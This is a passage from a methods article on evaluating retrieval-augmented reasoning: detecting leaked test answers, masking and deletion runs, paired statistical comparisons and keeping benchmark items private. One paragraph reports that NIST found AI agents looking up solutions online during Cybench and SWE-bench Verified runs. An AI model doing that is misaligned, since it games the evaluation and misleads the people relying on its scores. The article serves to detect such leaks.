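*ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) makes a more closely matched comparison. Its system inserts solved problems into a model's reasoning while the model works. The baseline tells the model to keep thinking without an example, and the control inserts random examples from the same collection. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B scored 22.2% in the baseline, 27.8% with random examples and 35.6% with retrieved ones, so random examples produced 5.6 of the 13.4 points gained. Across all five models tested, the averages were 42.0%, 42.9% and 47.6%, so random examples produced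 about one-sixth of the gain. The figures for any single model are rough because they come from 30 problems and three runs.

### Masking the answers

The third run keeps the retrieved entries but replaces each one's final answer with a neutral marker. The evaluator should mask every entry's answer, even if it differs from the reference answer for the test item. Masking only the matches would require the answer key, and the markers would then point the model to the most relevant entries.

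A program that removes only boxed answers from solutions would leave many answers in place. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses text patterns to find where the answer first appears in a solution to a MATH problem. Only 46.8% of the matches were in the box that conventionally marks a final answer, and others were in phrases such as "the answer should be 104". For AIME, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) looks for the correct whole number standing alone anywhere in the working. This catches early mentions but, when the answer is 4, can also flag an unrelated 4 in a calculation.

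A language model can handle less regular text. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a judge model is given the correct answer and checks whether a hint states it or an equivalent expression. Its instructions are not to solve the problem and to accept hints that describe only a method or a partial setup. To mask retrieved entries, the evaluator would give the judge each entry's own answer in place of the problem's correct answer.

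If masking the stated answers barely changes the score, they contributed little. If the score falls to what the system gets with random entries, the stated answers may account for most of the gain. The invented system gets 136 items right with the answers masked.

A masked copy of a test item still contains the working, so the masked score can include leaked help.

### Copying the nearest answer

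The fourth run uses no language model. As in Lewis and colleagues' copying test, a program submits the final answer from the highest-ranked entry. For multiple-choice questions, the program should copy the answer's text, not its letter, because the order of the options may differ.

Some copied answers will be correct by chance. To estimate how many, the evaluator pairs each question with the entry nearest to a different question and scores the copied answers again. In the invented example, copying gets 28 items right with the original pairs and four with the shuffled ones. The evaluator reads the 28 matching entries and finds that 24 are copies of test items and four match by chance.

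This run misses any copy that ranks second or third, as well as near-duplicates with different answers. Singh and colleagues made two similar checks. In a sample of test problems, they found that none of the highest-ranked entries had the same answer as the test problem. They also hid every entry whose answer matched the reference answer, and accuracy did not fall. But if hardly any retrieved entries had matching answers, hiding them could not have changed accuracy much, so the second check adds little to the first.

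The similarity filter caught a near-duplicate that comparing answers would probably have missed. One test problem asks for an angle between a square and a regular heptagon that share a side. The collection contained a problem with the same figure that asked for the exterior angle instead.

### Deleting the suspect entry or changing its answer

The fifth run deletes the suspect entries and any rewrites of them, and the next entries in the ranking take their places. In the invented example, the system got 22 of the 24 suspect items right before the deletion and 13 after it.

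In the sixth run, the evaluator puts the copies back but changes their answers to wrong ones. If the model gives the planted answer, it has probably copied it. To rule out chance, the evaluator can check how often the model gave the same wrong answer in the deletion run. In the example, the model gives the planted answer for nine of the 24 items, the correct answer for 12 and some other answer for three. It never gave a planted answer in the deletion run.

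The wrong answer planted in an entry has to be plausible, because a model may read and use the entry without ever repeating obvious nonsense. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) reports that a model never repeated random strings or absurd claims inserted into text it could see. A more sensitive test compared the probability of the same later text after the original and after an altered version. It detected influence at a rate of 54.4% when the model could see the altered text and 13.6% when it could not.

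The rest of the entry should also agree with the planted answer, since a solution that derives 4 and then concludes 5 can lead the model to reject that answer. *LastingBench* (2025) applies this principle to reading tests by rewriting the key evidence to fit the surrounding text but contradict what the model has memorized. This tests whether the model answers from the document or from memory.

### Dividing the gain

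The table gives the number of correct answers in the invented example.

| Run | 24 items with a copy | Other 176 items | All 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 11 | 99 | 110 (55%) |
| Random entries | 11 | 103 | 114 (57%) |
| Retrieved entries, answers masked | 16 | 120 | 136 (68%) |
| Retrieved entries, copies deleted | 13 | 128 | 141 (70.5%) |
| Retrieved entries, unaltered | 22 | 128 | 150 (75%) |

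There are two ways to divide the 20-point gain. In both, the difference between random entries and no retrieval is the effect of the longer prompt. Lookup is then either the loss from masking or the loss from deletion, and the rest of the gain is the contribution of method.

| Part of the gain | Using masking | Using deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | 2 points | 2 points |
| Method | 11 points | 13.5 points |
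| Lookup | 7 points | 4.5 points |

The two divisions differ for two reasons. On the 24 items with a copy, deletion leads to nine fewer correct answers and masking to only six fewer. The other three came from the copied working, so it is wrong to count them as legitimate help, as the masking method does. On the other 176 items, masking leads to eight fewer correct answers, even though the evaluator found no copies there. The missing results may have made good examples harder to follow, or the evaluator may have missed some near-duplicates.

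Reading the entries for those eight items may settle the question. Until then, lookup accounts for 4.5 to 8.5 points, and method accounts for the remaining 9.5 to 13.5. Lookup's share is 4.5 points if all eight losses come from masking damage, and 8.5 points if they all come from undetected leaks.

Deletion estimates the score without the known leaks, here 70.5%, but it doesn't show how often the model copied. The model got 13 of the 24 items right without the copies, yet it may have copied those answers when the copies were there. Changing the answers gives better evidence of copying. Evaluators should rely on deletion for a corrected score and look at both tests to learn how the model behaves.

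Small parts of the gain can easily be noise. Suppose retrieval turns 52 wrong answers into right ones and 12 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain of 40 items (20 points) has a standard error of about eight items (four points), which gives a margin of roughly eight points either way. If random entries correct 16 answers and spoil 12, the net gain of four items has a standard error of about five and could well be zero. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses these counts of changed answers.

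Singh and colleagues applied McNemar's test to Qwen3-4B's results on MATH500. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, retrieval helped on 26.5% of problems and hurt on 2.0%, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the best scores at any limit were 96.1% with retrieval and 93.7% without, so the large gain depends on the limit. A paired test like McNemar's can show that a gain is real but not what caused it. Much of this gain may come from retrieval helping the model finish within the limit.

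### The deletion audit of limited-memory models

Deleting an entry removes an answer from the pool only if no other entry supplies it. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested this with a model trained to look up facts in a database instead of storing them in its weights. They asked about each fact under three conditions:

1. The fact is in the database and retrieval is on.
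2. The fact is deleted and retrieval is on.
3. The fact is deleted and retrieval is off.

Comparing only the first two conditions would show that the model still knows some deleted facts, but not how. The third condition separates the possible sources. For each fact f,

L(f) = 1 if the answer is correct in condition 3, and 0 otherwise

R(f) = 1 if the answer is correct in condition 2 but wrong in condition 3, and 0 otherwise

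The average of L estimates how often the weights supply the deleted fact, and the average of R estimates how often other database entries supply it. Condition 3 turns retrieval off, so the database contents don't matter and the condition is the no-retrieval baseline for the same questions.

Raeesi and Roed used the model's released database and 12 small ones of their own, and phrased the questions in six ways. They deleted each fact under all its known names and collected 12,228 pairs of answers from conditions 2 and 3. The model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time with retrieval off. With retrieval on, it answered correctly 0.7% of the time using the released database and 13.6% using databases with added decoys, which are differently worded entries that lead to the same answer. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, another entry still gave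 Washington, D.C. as the seat of the US government.

The effect can be much larger than the 13.6% average. In the decoy database about countries, other entries restored about 35% of the deleted answers, compared with a score of roughly 58% before deletion. The decoy database about politicians lowers the average, but it scored almost zero even before deletion, so it could not show whether deleted facts survive. An evaluator should therefore run the deletion test on items that the system gets right when the entry is present.

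The audit covers one model with 382 million parameters and questions about single facts. Its conditions are harder to interpret for reasoning problems. A correct answer without retrieval may come from reasoning or memory, and a correct answer after deletion may come from a theorem that the system is supposed to find. Someone has to read what the system retrieved after the deletion to tell whether it was legitimate help or another copy of the answer.

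### RAGStress: a pool that contains the test answers on purpose

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) changed stored answers on a large scale. They rewrote all 14,042 MMLU test items as short reference articles, each containing the question, the options and the correct answer. They then had a language model make 12 corrupted versions of each article, using four kinds of error at three levels of severity. Five models answered 700 of the original questions, with five articles retrieved for each question. The retriever and index stayed the same, and a filter determined which version of the articles the system could search.

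The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The columns for changed and contradicted answers show averages over the three levels of severity. In the contradicted version, the article gives the correct answer and then asserts a different one.

| Model | No retrieval | Correct articles | Answer changed | Answer contradicted | All versions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
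| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 74.7 |

With correct articles, all five models score at least 98.6%, however well they do on their own. Llama 3.1 8B only had to read the answer to gain 56 points, though the paper's introduction presents this gain as a sign of what retrieval can do. Scores with correct articles don't measure how well any of these models would reason about a new problem.

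The benchmark can show how well a model resists a wrong entry, and Yang and colleagues describe it as a stress test rather than a general ranking of models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B are almost equal with correct articles but 45 points apart when the articles contain wrong answers. The test that mixes all versions is milder, because a correct article may be among the five the model receives.

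These results also show two limits of the answer-changing run. First, following a planted answer doesn't prove that the model needed the entry. Qwen3-32B answers 83.1% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 29.9% with wrong articles, so the wrong articles changed its answer from right to wrong on at least 53% of the questions. Second, a model that rejects wrong answers may still benefit from leaked correct ones. Correct articles raise Opus 4.6's accuracy by 21 points, while wrong ones lower it by only four, possibly because the model checks a stored answer against its own reasoning and adopts it only if it seems right.

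Two other results need caution. Irrelevant material lowered average scores by less than five points, but the researchers added it to articles that still contained the correct answer. Ignoring such additions is easier than ignoring an entirely irrelevant entry. The baseline for Llama 3.1 8B is also surprisingly low, since Lyu and colleagues measured 68.9% for that model on MMLU. The scoring program takes the first letter from A to D in the response, so it might read "Based on" as answer B. If this happened often without retrieval, the reported gain is larger than the real one.

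The same collection could test transfer between questions if the evaluator hid the articles made from each tested item and its near-duplicates.

### Benchmarks that separate finding from reasoning

Some benchmarks are designed to separate reasoning from lookup. The *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) contains research questions that doctoral students wrote from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. Each question comes with a small fixed library of documents and a list of the concepts needed to solve it, such as theorems and formulas. The students checked that no document in the library gives the answer. The table shows the four settings and the percentage of correct answers in each.

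| What the model receives | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 |
| Question and required concepts | 75.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Question and relevant documents | 62.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 |
| Question, relevant documents and distracting ones | 51.2 | 71.1 | 53.7 |

The concepts raise the average by 19.5 points without revealing the final answer, which is good evidence that knowledge of methods can help. But someone who already knew the solution chose them, so they also indicate which ideas matter. When the model has to find the concepts in relevant documents, the average falls by 12.5 points. Distracting documents lower it by another 11.7 points, to below the score with no documents.

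Part of that loss may come from how the researchers prepared the input. To fit the models' limits, they shortened long texts to 30,000 characters by cutting out the middle. Many theoretical papers are longer, so the cut may have removed a needed theorem. The loss would then reflect missing evidence as well as poor reading.

The benchmark's protection against models answering from memory is also temporary. The students accepted a question only if a model without web access, such as DeepSeek-R1, failed it three times. Newer models still answer more than half of the questions without any documents, through memory, better reasoning or both. Passing the filter is weak evidence of how later models will perform without documents, so each new model needs its own no-retrieval run.

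Lin and colleagues' HybridRAG-Bench has 2,869 questions generated from recent papers on AI, governance and bioinformatics. A language model writes each question from a chain of linked facts from the papers and the supporting text. The table shows Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy when it reasons step by step without retrieval, then its accuracy with ordinary text retrieval.

| Type of question | AI | Governance | Bioinformatics |
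|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 25.2 → 53.6 | 27.5 → 51.7 | 32.2 → 51.7 |
| Several facts, difficult | 23.8 → 29.3 | 21.0 → 23.5 | 22.6 → 22.1 |
| Counterfactual | 87.0 → 48.5 | 91.9 → 23.4 | 83.4 → 40.7 |

Retrieval helps a lot when the model has to find one fact, but very little on difficult questions where it has to combine several. The overall gain on this benchmark is therefore mainly evidence of better lookup.

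The counterfactual questions ask how a result would change if, for example, the researchers had used a different method. The model can usually answer these from general knowledge, and retrieved text makes it much less accurate, perhaps because it stops going beyond the passages. These questions can distort overall accuracy. For governance, the figures by question type imply that retrieval raises accuracy from 39.0% to 43.8% with the counterfactual questions included, and from 27.5% to 48.3% without them.

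Systems that also search the network of linked facts do better on the difficult questions. The best, EvoReasoner, scores between 49% and 56%. But the benchmark's questions come from that same network, so it contains the chain of facts behind each one. This gives these systems an advantage they might not have with questions written independently, though it isn't strictly a leak.

A question that seems to need several steps may also have a shortcut. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do without connecting the supporting facts. In this test, models kept up to 96.7% of their normal score on an older benchmark, MultiHop-RAG, but at most 23.6% on the paper's new questions. The paper describes these figures as shares of questions, but they are ratios of scores. The new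 questions are also much harder, with a top score of 31.9 compared with 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG.

### Replacing names, and the problem of difficulty

Another way to keep a model from answering from memory is to alter existing questions. SeedRG, presented in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the people, places and other entities in a question and its supporting documents with unfamiliar ones of the same type. For example, a question about the singer of a real reggae band becomes one about the singer of an invented band. SeedRG checks that the chain of reasoning has the same structure as the original, and rejects the new question if a model answers it correctly without documents in any of three attempts.

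The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 74 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several documents.

| Model | Original, no documents | Original, with documents | Altered, no documents | Altered, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0 | 83.8 | 1.4 | 43.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 | 93.2 | 13.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1 | 81.1 | 4.1 | 51.4 |

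The replacement makes it harder for a model to answer from memory, since scores without documents fall sharply. But scores with the correct documents also fall, by 20 to 41 points. If the altered questions are harder for other reasons too, a lower score doesn't measure how much the original score depended on memory.

A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that losing memorized answers doesn't explain the whole drop. GPT-5 answered 50% of the original questions without documents and 83.8% with them. Even if it got all the first group right again, it must have used the documents to answer at least 68% of the questions it had missed. On the altered questions, it answered only 43%. The same comparison gives at least 87% against 73% for Claude, and at least 73% against 51% for Gemini. However, partial memories may also have helped the models read the original documents.

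The pattern does not hold on QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With documents, GPT-5 answered 85% of the altered questions correctly, more than the calculated minimum of 72% for unfamiliar original questions. These comparisons are suggestive at best because the samples contain only 70 to 100 questions.

Liu and colleagues argue that keeping the structure of the reasoning preserves its difficulty. Their check compares the facts and the links between them, so it may miss awkward wording or a passage that no longer makes sense with the new names. Their filter also removes questions that a model can easily guess, which makes the remaining set harder.

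In math problems, evaluators usually change the numbers rather than the names, which can also change the difficulty. If Mary bakes nine cookies instead of ten, they divide evenly among the three shapes, and a solver who forgets to round up still gets the right answer. To check whether the original and altered versions are equally difficult, an evaluator can have people solve both with the same supporting texts. If people do equally well on both but the model does worse on the altered version, memory becomes a more likely explanation.

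## Reporting a result and keeping the test items unseen

Readers can't tell from a score alone whether the evaluator ran any of these checks, and there is no settled format for reporting them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". For retrieval on reasoning tasks, the record should contain at least the following.

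| What to publish | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| A frozen snapshot of the knowledge base and its index | Whether a second run would search the same texts |
| The source and date of each entry | Whether an entry could derive from a test item |
| The fold file and the rule for grouping items | Whether an item or its near-duplicate was in its own pool |
| The filter, its threshold and the texts it compared | Which kinds of copy could have passed |
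| The share of items with a flagged entry | How much of the score leaks could affect |
| The no-retrieval baseline, with the same attempts and token limit | How much retrieval added |
| Scores with and without the flagged items | Whether the gain depends on those items |
| Retrieval logs, with the text the model received | Whether the other checks missed something |

### What each part of the record is for

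Knowledge bases can change soon after a test. In *CHSR-RRF*, Ateya, Ndum and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval for Cameroonian school exams on 74,018 passages from past papers, solutions and textbooks, and froze a copy for the evaluation. They have since rebuilt the live database, which now holds only a small part of the collection, so nobody could reproduce their corpus figures without the frozen copy. They compared six retrieval methods on 61 of their 126 questions, and must reload the collection before they can run the comparison on all 126.

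The snapshot should include the index as well as the texts, because the size of the corpus doesn't show how many passages vector search can return. In this collection, 7,786 passages (10.5%) had no vector, so vector search could never return them. They included about one in six of the passages on physics and chemistry.

A paper has to state what its filter removes and when the filter runs. Ateya and colleagues use "leakage" for passages from the wrong subject or school level, not for copied answers. Running their filter before the search cut the share of such passages from 76% to 17%, but running it after the search left no relevant passages.

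*L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a small language model, reports its filter in a useful way. It gives both conditions for removing a training text (a shared 13-gram and an overlap ratio of at least 0.60) and reports 23 removals, of which 11 matched one benchmark and six matched each of two others. It adds that this doesn't prove the data are clean. Such a count is most informative when reported with the number of texts examined and the results of a test with planted copies.

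*Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, offers a good procedure for selecting test items by date. Before any scored run, the researchers fixed a list of the models' training cutoffs, the latest of which was January 31, 2026. They added 30 days and accepted only contest problems that appeared after March 2. Because they had fixed the list in advance, they could not move this date after seeing the scores. They also discovered that an automatic check was testing the models through one provider's default route while the study used another. The record should therefore name the provider as well as the model version.

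Corrected scores are easier to trust when the counts are published too. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that a better detector flagged 11 BrowseComp answers from a multi-agent run. After a rerun with the leaks blocked, five were still correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Losing six of 1,266 answers would lower the score by 0.47 points, but the reported drop of 0.55 corresponds to seven. Readers can find this small discrepancy only because Anthropic published the counts, and results for each item would explain it.

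Evaluators can search saved logs for leaks they weren't looking for during the test. NIST used an AI tool to search its old transcripts and found agents that had looked up solutions online. These cases made up at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls leaks during the test the easiest kind to check for, because the evaluator already has the transcripts, while checking for leaks in training requires access to the training data or assumptions about how models memorize.

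Han and colleagues recommend that developers of search agents describe their filters and audits and report the scores after applying them. They ask for complete logs from open agents but accept summaries from proprietary ones. Summaries are a weak substitute because they usually leave out the retrieved text, which readers need to recognise when an agent has looked up the answer.

The record should also list the versions that the evaluator tried, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a result came from the planned procedure or was the best of twenty attempts. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to document each change to their procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

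### The uncertainty of a paired comparison

Suppose that, on n items, retrieval turns b wrong answers into right ones and c right answers into wrong ones. Each item then contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the gain, which gives

difference = (b − c)/n

variance = ((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n

The standard error is the square root of the variance. With 60 items, as in two years of AIME, and b = 5 and c = 2, the gain is 3/60, or 5.0 points. The variance is (7/60 − 0.0025)/60, or about 0.0019, so the standard error is about 4.4 points. The 95% margin is about 8.5 points either way, so the result is compatible with no gain.

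*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends the approximation behind that margin for more than about 100 questions. An exact calculation is safer with fewer. If retrieval made no difference, each of the seven changed answers would be equally likely to switch from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur 45% of the time.

Two scores alone, say 86.7% and 91.7%, don't determine the standard error of the difference. If retrieval corrected three answers and spoiled none, the standard error would be 2.8 points. If retrieval corrected eight and spoiled five, it would be 6.0. A paper can report these two counts in one line. Without them, a reader has to treat the two runs as unrelated, which gives a standard error of 5.7 points.

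Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating before a test whether it has enough questions. If answers change at the rates in this example, an evaluator needs about 360 questions, or 12 years of AIME exams, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five points.

Related items add to the uncertainty, because ten versions of one problem carry less information than ten different problems. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlated results within each group of related items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. An evaluator can use the groups made for the folds as the clusters. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for paired and clustered comparisons.

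A language model that grades answers adds error of its own. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt made standard errors 53% to 70% too small. Those tests concerned safety and ideology, where grading is partly a matter of judgement. The problem should be much smaller for AIME, where the answers are whole numbers that a program can compare.

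### Repeated runs and repeated folds

Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark is only a sample of the possible questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise, but reducing data noise requires more questions.

With repeated runs, the evaluator first calculates a difference for each item:

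dᵢ = share correct with retrieval − share correct without it

The standard error is then √(Var(d)/n), where n is still the number of items. A common mistake is to count five runs of 60 items as 300 independent results. In the example, that would shrink the standard error from 4.4 points to 2.0 and make a gain of 5.0 look significant.

Averaging over repeated answers to each question can still make scores much more precise. Miller gives an example of a single model answering questions whose difficulty is spread evenly. Four answers per question halve the variance of its score, and no number of repetitions can remove more than two thirds of it. Comparisons of two models on the same questions often benefit more, because each question's difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that averaging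 lowers the smallest detectable difference from about eight points to between two and four. The gain may be smaller in tests of retrieval if retrieval reliably helps on some items and harms others, since that variation remains however often the evaluator repeats the test.

Repeating the fold assignment with new shuffles averages out a different source of chance variation, which is how the items were divided into pools. Each shuffle gives a test item a different set of solved problems to draw on. Reporting the score for each of several shuffles shows how much the division affects the result, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty due to the benchmark's limited number of items.

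The spread between fold scores doesn't give a valid standard error either, because the folds are not independent. With five folds, any two pools share three quarters of their items, and an unusually helpful solution to item 57 can raise the scores of the other four folds. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proved that no formula for estimating the variance of the cross-validation score is unbiased for every kind of data.

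In a simulation by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021, *Cross-validation*), a classifier learned from 90 cases with 1,000 features each. Confidence intervals that should have missed the true value 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. A language model depends far less on its retrieval pool than this classifier did on its training data, so the intervals are probably closer to the right width for retrieval. It is still prudent to treat the paired standard error as a minimum when the pools come from folds.

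### Who holds the test items

A complete record makes a result easier to check, but publishing the test items with it would spoil them for later use. Maintainers can protect the items in several ways.

One way to keep test items unseen is to keep the test set private and run it for developers. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a public leaderboard but releases only examples that are not part of the live test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a NIST program announced in July 2026 also withholds its data from developers. The program begins with vision-language models in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

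Developers can't remove copies of private test items from a knowledge base on their own, because they aren't allowed to read the items. The custodian can run the filter instead, if the developer hands over the knowledge base. Alternatively, the custodian can publish a cryptographic hash of each 13-gram in the test set. Anyone can calculate a hash from the words, but it's hard to recover the words from the hash. The developer then hashes the 13-grams in the knowledge base and removes the texts that match. This method finds word-for-word copies but not paraphrases, and each match reveals a little about the test.

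A maintainer can also publish part of the test and keep the rest private. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian innovation ministry's site, suggests using the private part as a control, because a system that does much better on the public part has probably benefited from leaks. The comparison is crude because the two parts contain different questions. With 200 questions in each and scores near 70%, the gap has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the comparison would reliably reveal only large leaks. The post also argues that the private part has to be large, since developers can generate training questions from whatever is public.

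Gated downloads, which require users to request access, offer weaker protection because one user can upload the data again where others can get it without requesting access. This has happened with HLE and GPQA, which both have copies on Hugging Face.

Canary strings, which mark a dataset so that developers can filter it out, also depend on cooperation, since people can delete them from copies. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that neither MATH nor MMLU has one. A canary in a retrieved entry is therefore good evidence of a leak, but a missing canary is only weak evidence that nothing leaked. *Benchmark Contamination* suggests putting canaries in the answer key, so that finding one shows that a system reached the answers and not just the questions.

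*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, tries to detect leaks of its private items with a canary string that appears on every private item and in the public repository. If a model reproduces the string although its developers never had access to the repository, the maintainers infer that the private items leaked. But developers may not know whether a web crawl included the repository. Separate strings for the public and private data would show more clearly whether the private items leaked.

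### How a test gives its own questions away

Private test items become less private each time someone uses them. If a search agent pastes a question into a search engine, the search company receives it and may store it, and the company's staff or later systems may gain access to it. Rewording the question doesn't necessarily help, because an agent tends to search for the details that make a problem distinctive. The query doesn't include the answer, but anyone who can solve the problem can supply it.

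Other services also receive test material. A commercial model's developer receives every question sent to that model, even with search switched off. The provider of a hosted encoder receives the text it encodes, and the provider of a hosted grading model often receives the most sensitive combination, the question together with its reference answer. The evaluator can run the encoder and the grader locally and search a stored pool. Where that isn't possible, a contract can forbid the provider from keeping or training on the data, though the evaluator usually can't verify compliance.

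It is sensible to run the tests without web access before those with live search, and to assume after the live search that the questions are no longer secret. A maintainer with 600 private items could use 200 in each round and then retire them. Retired items can serve as public examples or knowledge base entries, as long as the remaining test set contains no near-duplicates of them.

Published logs can cause another leak because they may contain the question, the retrieved solution and the final answer on one page. Han and colleagues blacked out the reasoning and answer in the example they printed, but put their complete logs on Hugging Face, the site where they had found the leaks. For a test still in use, the evaluator can publish item numbers, web addresses, flags and scores, and show the full text only to auditors.

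### Secrecy against reproducibility

Keeping test items secret protects against both training and search. New questions don't give the same protection once they are public. *Benchmark Contamination* notes that if a benchmark is generated in the morning, an agent can find it by that evening.

Openness lets outsiders find mistakes, such as a wrong reference answer, a near-duplicate in the pool or a grading program that misreads responses. With a private test, readers have to trust the custodian, who may have commercial ties to the developer. ISED therefore recommends disclosing such ties and making transparency the default, with more detail for trusted bodies than for the public.

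In a dissertation, Dammu instead generates new questions from explicit evidence and keeps the intermediate steps open to audit. Dammu aims to keep results comparable across question sets, which requires the sets to be equally difficult.

For most benchmarks, delayed release is a reasonable compromise. The evaluator publishes a cryptographic hash of the test set and everything in the record except the live items and the logs that reveal them. After retiring the items, the maintainer releases them with the logs. Outsiders can then confirm with the hash that the items are the original ones, and repeat the analysis. Until then, an independent auditor with access to the items should check at least a sample. Delayed release doesn't suit cases where someone must act on the result right away, such as a hospital deciding whether to buy a system. The hospital needs an audit before it decides, or a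 test of its own.

### Judging an invented claim

A company announces that its model "reasons eight points better" with a library of two million worked solutions. On 200 questions from a public physics benchmark, its score rises from 140 correct answers (70%) to 156 (78%). Beyond these figures, the company reports only that it ran each version once and removed test questions from the library with a 13-gram Jaccard filter at a threshold of 0.8.

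The first missing fact is how many answers retrieval changed. If it corrected 22 answers and made 6 correct ones wrong, the standard error is 2.6 points and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain. If it corrected 50 and made 34 wrong, the standard error is 4.5 points and chance remains a plausible explanation.

The second number to report is how many questions retrieved a copy of themselves. At this threshold, the filter doesn't remove a page containing a word-for-word copy of a 60-word question if the page is longer than 72 words. Suppose 22 answers improved and six got worse, and the logs contain retrieved copies of 20 questions. On those 20, the model got nine right without retrieval and 19 with it. On the other 180, its correct answers rose from 131 to 137, a gain of 3.3 points with a standard error of 2.3. Most of the announced gain would then come from questions with leaked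 answers, and the rest could be chance.

For now, the evidence shows only that the model scored higher on these questions with this library. If a containment filter and a reading of the logs found no copies or close variants, and the baseline had the same token limit, the first set of counts would be good evidence of a real gain from retrieval. A run with the answers masked would then help show whether the gain came from the methods in the solutions. But if the company chose the number of retrieved entries by trying several values on the same 200 questions, the eight-point gain would probably be an overestimate even with a clean library.
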